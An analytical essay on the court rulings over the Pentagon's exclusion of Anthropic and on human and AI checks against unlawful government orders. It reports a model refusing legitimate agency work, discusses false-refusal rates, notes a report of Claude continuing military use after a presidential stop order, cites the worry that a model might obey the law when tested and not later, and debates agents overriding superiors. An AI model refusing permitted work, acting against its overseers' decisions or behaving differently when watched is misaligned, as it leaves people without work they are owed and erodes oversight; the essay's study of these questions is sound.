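In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case went on. In a passage quoted by Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* cautioned against reading much into that order. It also noted that the Justice Department had argued the court couldn't suspend the exclusion because the statute doesn't expressly grant that power.

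On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The argument depended on how § 4713 defines a supply-chain risk, which exists if "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company that openly stated its contract terms.

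Katsas answered that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". This reading has some merit. A weapon failure matters even if the supplier acted on principle. Congress also wrote "any person" rather than "adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list.

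Katsas's opinion relies on how Anthropic trains Claude as evidence that the model might fail. The company teaches its models a set of principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The judges thought this was "ample support" for the Department's conclusion, and said courts owe officials "more deference" on national security assessments.

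The evidence looks weaker when set beside Lin's findings. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Every rival model is also a black box, so if unpredictability makes a supplier a risk, all of the Department's AI suppliers are risks.

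Katsas also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On speech, he found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI. On due process, he found that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. The statute lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons. Calling the notice prompt is somewhat generous, since Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the formal determination of 3 March only on 19 March. The Department answered its request for reconsideration in early June.

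Katsas summed up the majority's approach when he wrote that in the American system the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He did not deny that there were risks on both sides, and described Claude's potential for misuse in war as obvious.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk as aimed at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She relied on the record of what Congress was trying to do and on the surrounding words, since manipulation listed after sabotage and malice is naturally the underhand kind. Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but that must be a slip, because her own words support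 the opposite.

She also said that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on its product becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" if the Department finds the limit unreasonable. A mapping company whose licence covers 500 users, and whose software locks out the 501st, declines to allow a function in the same sense. The majority could reply that an agency must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Those conditions would protect the mapping company if judges examined them closely, but may not protect it much if they defer to the agency. In Anthropic's case, the Department could have bought from someone else, which was an obvious less intrusive measure.

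### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws. Lin's ruling covers the order to civilian agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit's covers only the exclusion from the Department's procurement under § 4713. Because § 3252 concerns adversaries and § 4713 concerns "any person", a company can fall under the second statute but not the first. Neither court has to follow the other. As a result, civilian agencies may use Claude and military contractors may use it for their other business, but the Department can keep it out of its own information systems and the contracts that supply them.

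The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so it would be odd if he was punishing Anthropic's speech with one and only managing a supply risk with the other. The judges differed mainly in how they applied deference. Lin compared the stated reason with how officials had behaved, including their threat to compel Anthropic to supply the product they called dangerous. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to whether the Department could reasonably see a risk. Under the majority's approach, a decision will usually survive review if officials offer a plausible reason for it, even if that was not their main reason.

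Both courts agreed that the Department decides which AI it buys, which is one part of the authority claim. But Katsas's sentence about balancing risks assigns the decision to the executive rather than to a company. Congress plainly can set its own limits, and the sentence has no bearing on whether it should.

Neither court decided whether surveillance law or the rules on autonomous weapons are adequate. Lin's earlier ruling of 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, opens by calling the disagreement over Claude's limits "an important public debate". She did not need to settle that debate to decide whether the government had retaliated. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Department could treat the restrictions as a supply risk, which it could do whether the law behind "all lawful uses" was good or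 bad. Only someone the government had watched or harmed could ask a court to decide whether the law is adequate, and they would face all the obstacles that Anthropic avoided.

### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. A majority of the court's active judges must agree, and such rehearings are rare. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the panel relied on a dictionary, although Congress's statements about the law show that lawmakers had different threats in mind. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that those who filed briefs urging the court to take the case included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians.

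The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but a divided panel and a new reading of a little-used statute make a rehearing more likely. Even if the court grants the request, the exclusion will stay in force in the meantime unless the judges suspend it, which they refused to do in April.

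In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the appeal on 2 April. Her August judgment has largely overtaken that appeal, because a preliminary injunction lasts only until the judge decides the case. To undo the judgment, the government would need to file a new appeal, normally within 60 days, and it is unclear whether it has. If it has, and the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation while the full D.C. Circuit lets Katsas's opinion stand, two federal appeals courts will have given opposite accounts of why the government acted. The Supreme Court would then have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

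## Watchdogs, lawyers and the ability to refuse an order

A lawsuit over secret surveillance usually depends on someone inside the government revealing it first. Under American law, this isn't left entirely to leakers. Inspectors general investigate misconduct, military lawyers advise commanders, and privacy officers and an oversight board examine surveillance programmes. The argument that existing law and oversight are sufficient relies heavily on these officials because they can see classified work that judges and most legislators never hear about, but none of them can order a programme to stop.

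### Inspectors general

Under a 1978 law, each large department has an inspector general, who can read its records, subpoena documents from its contractors and report to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has less freedom than most, because the defense secretary can halt an inquiry that involves war plans, intelligence or certain other secrets if he thinks national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Many of the AI uses at issue involve such secrets.

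On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The White House gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and Trump called such dismissals very common. Ronald Reagan removed all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, but since 2022 the law has required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken this law. She didn't reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

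The Pentagon inspector general's office still functions. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken Department rules by sending details of a coming attack in Yemen from his own phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had declined an interview, and he called the report an exoneration. In September 2025 he had complained that the inspector general process was "weaponized" and announced an end to anonymous complaints. His criticism had some merit, because a baseless complaint can hold up an officer's promotion for months. But an analyst who thinks a secret programme is illegal has good reason to hide her name from the people running it.

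### Military lawyers

Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, check targets, rules of engagement and new weapons against the law of war. Statutes forbid anyone in the Department to interfere with their independent advice, but a commander may reject it.

In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and don't act as "roadblocks". Hegseth, a former infantry officer, has long argued that over-cautious legal advice gets soldiers killed. This can happen, and lawyers have a reason to be over-cautious because nobody blames them for a strike that didn't take place. But he didn't accuse either man of giving any specific bad advice, so their successors had to guess what advice might get them fired. In September he also agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department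 as temporary immigration judges.

NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at the command running strikes on suspected drug boats thought the strikes might be illegal, but more senior officials overruled him. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that any Pentagon lawyer who knew of the operations had raised such concerns. If NBC was right, the lawyer objected as his job required, but his objection did not stop the strikes.

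### Privacy officers and the oversight board

Congress requires the main security departments and intelligence agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers, who review programmes, hear complaints and report to Congress. It doesn't require a minimum number of staff to support them. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, dismissed nearly everyone in its civil rights and civil liberties office, saying the office had obstructed immigration enforcement. After a lawsuit, the department agreed to keep the office open and hire some staff.

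The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines counterterrorism programmes across the government. No party may hold more than three of its five seats, and its members can read classified records. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked an adequate statutory basis, more than a year before an appeals court agreed. However, it took up the question only after Edward Snowden's leak.

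In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican and no quorum. His lawyers argued that a president may dismiss such officials at will because Congress had not protected them from removal. Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone searches in 2009, ruled for two of the members in May, but an appeals court suspended his order. At the start of 2026 the board still had fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum.

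The administration's legal position is a version of the authority claim, that the president should decide who works for him because voters chose him and not the watchdogs. This has some merit, since a watchdog nobody could remove might abuse the job. But elected legislators created these offices by statute, partly to find out what presidents weren't telling them. An administration weakens its own case if it answers critics by pointing to existing oversight while leaving the oversight offices empty.

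### The duty to disobey

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys such an order can't cite it as a defence if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful.

American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. William Calley, an Army lieutenant, argued in his defence that he had been following orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, had landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, got the villagers out, and reported the killings.

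The duty is narrow because armies can't function if every soldier debates every order, and a soldier who wrongly refuses a lawful order can go to prison. The duty therefore protects people much better from massacres than from surveillance. An analyst ordered to search purchased location records can hardly call the order manifestly unlawful when her agency's lawyers have approved the search and no court has ruled against such searches. A separate law shields many civilian employees from punishment for refusing to break the law, but it doesn't cover employees of the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

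Even restating the duty has become controversial. In November 2025 Senators Slotkin and Kelly, who later worked on limits for military AI, joined four House Democrats in a video telling troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behaviour, "punishable by death", and Hegseth tried to reduce Kelly's retired rank until a judge blocked him in February 2026. The White House said the video encouraged troops to defy lawful orders. The video can fairly be criticised for not identifying any illegal order, but it stated the law correctly.

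### When software does the work

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Any of them could refuse, work slowly or warn a friend. Suppose a programme needs 500 people and each has an independent one percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If software cuts the staff to five, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

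Real people aren't independent. They copy their colleagues, and managers choose those who seem reliable. The NSA collected phone records in bulk for seven years under court orders before Snowden leaked one, so each person's chance may be far below one percent. But the direction of the effect seems right, and it doesn't depend on any change in the written law.

Resistance from inside government can also achieve less than it seems to. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials and the FBI's director prepared to resign over part of a secret NSA programme, and President Bush changed it. The part they objected to most, bulk collection of records about Americans' internet messages, stopped for a few months. The officials had forced the government to find a better legal basis, and the collection resumed under an order from the FISA court.

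### Agents that refuse illegal acts

One proposal is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes government work should obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, even when their superiors tell them not to. By agents they mean systems that can do computer work as well as human experts. They call an agent that is loyal to its boss and treats the law only as a risk to manage an "AI henchman". Because a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, they think an "imperfectly loyal human workforce" is an important safeguard that AI henchmen would weaken.

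Their other argument is about punishment. If a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner goes blind, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute covers only a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. The agent also has no fear of prison. Since the law already keeps many convicted criminals out of the FBI and the armed forces, O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar AI agents that haven't proved they follow the law. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) urge officials to check this before giving agents government power.

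The proposal fits the government's argument well. Officials objected to limits that a company wrote, but these limits would come from legislatures and courts. A department that wants models for "any lawful use" loses none of those uses if its models refuse unlawful ones, provided the models can distinguish between the two.

### Who tells the model what the law is

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell the difference. An agent that relies on its own reading of the law may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive will probably never come before a court. Purchased data is an example. After *Chatrie*, a model might predict that judges would treat buying a month of location records as a search, while the agency's lawyers advise that the purchase is legal.

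The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A model that had to accept these interpretations would have gone along with the 2001 memos that claimed dragnet surveillance was legal. But allowing a model to reject them would let it overrule an elected president's lawyers, and the Constitution may not let Congress require that. Human officials face the same conflict, but they reach different answers, and one may resign or go to Congress, while thousands of copies of one model would probably all give the same answer.

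Courts could create a similar problem if one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose in *Law at the Speed of AI* that agents be given the relevant statutes and rulings at the moment they act. This would keep a model from relying on law that had changed since its training, but somebody would still have to choose and interpret the rules. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make legal compliance last, given research on how models behave. A model might follow the law during testing and stop later. This is a serious objection to relying on such agents alone, though human officials who pass a background check sometimes break the law too.

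Companies mostly decide what their models refuse to do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January. The constitution says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". But Anthropic told *Time* that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri infers that the constitution doesn't govern those models at all, which is a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic's. Even on Anthropic's wording, the models that soldiers use may not be trained to refuse such requests.

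Abiri wants public institutions to set these principles. In 2023, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a set of principles, which overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Laws have more democratic legitimacy than either set, but an agent that obeyed every statute could still track the nurse in Denver through purchased records.

### A refusal at the wrong moment

The Department has argued the opposite, that a model without unrestricted access could prove faulty in combat and endanger troops, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted this concern when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas had said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic answered that it had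 no kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Department will need new versions, each of which Anthropic trains.

The worry is reasonable, but the examples on record don't include a failure in battle. The best-known are the commercial model's refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Abiri cites reports that Claude went on processing targets in the Iran campaign during a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the government, after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it.

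The episode at the disease agency does show that models refuse legitimate work, and even a low error rate could cause a lot of trouble. Suppose agencies send a model 100,000 requests a day, one of which is illegal. If the model refused that one and one in 1,000 of the legitimate ones, it would make about 100 false refusals for each correct one, and officials would soon learn to ignore them all.

It makes sense to put refusals where there is time to check them, because a wrong refusal that would delay an office worker by a few minutes could kill a ship's crew. A model could decline to compile a list of protesters, or to plan a strike on a hospital, and send the request to a lawyer. The limits on software that aims an interceptor should be set and tested beforehand, not reconsidered when a missile is 20 seconds away. In cases between these two, a model could warn an officer and let her override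 it with a written reason, so that a person remains responsible.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state control the refusal rules and the logs, and treat companies' models as replaceable parts. Their design, which they haven't tested, also requires human approval before any strike. It would remove the supplier's veto and let the military switch models if one declined a task. But if the Department can rewrite the refusal rules, they offer little protection from the Department's own leaders. Congress could set the most important rules by statute. That might also reassure suppliers, because the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier's motives don't matter, so even a company whose model refused only illegal tasks could in principle be a supply-chain risk.

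### Whether better records make up for fewer people

Defenders of automation can reply that the software's logs make up for the missing witnesses, since people often keep poor records. For example, Signal had automatically deleted some of Hegseth's messages, so investigators had to rely partly on a magazine's published copy.

The NSA's experience supports the reply only in part. In 2013 its inspector general told Congress of 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance systems. One man looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a routine review of searches caught him four days later. Another monitored foreign women's phones for about five years, until a woman he was involved with became suspicious and told someone.

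The reviews worked when somebody read the records and knew what to look for. Automation would help, because a model could read far more records than human auditors can. But its findings would still have to go to an inspector general, the oversight board or someone else independent. Records are also most useful after the harm is done. A perfect log of My Lai could have helped investigators convict more of the killers, but Thompson rescued people during the massacre.
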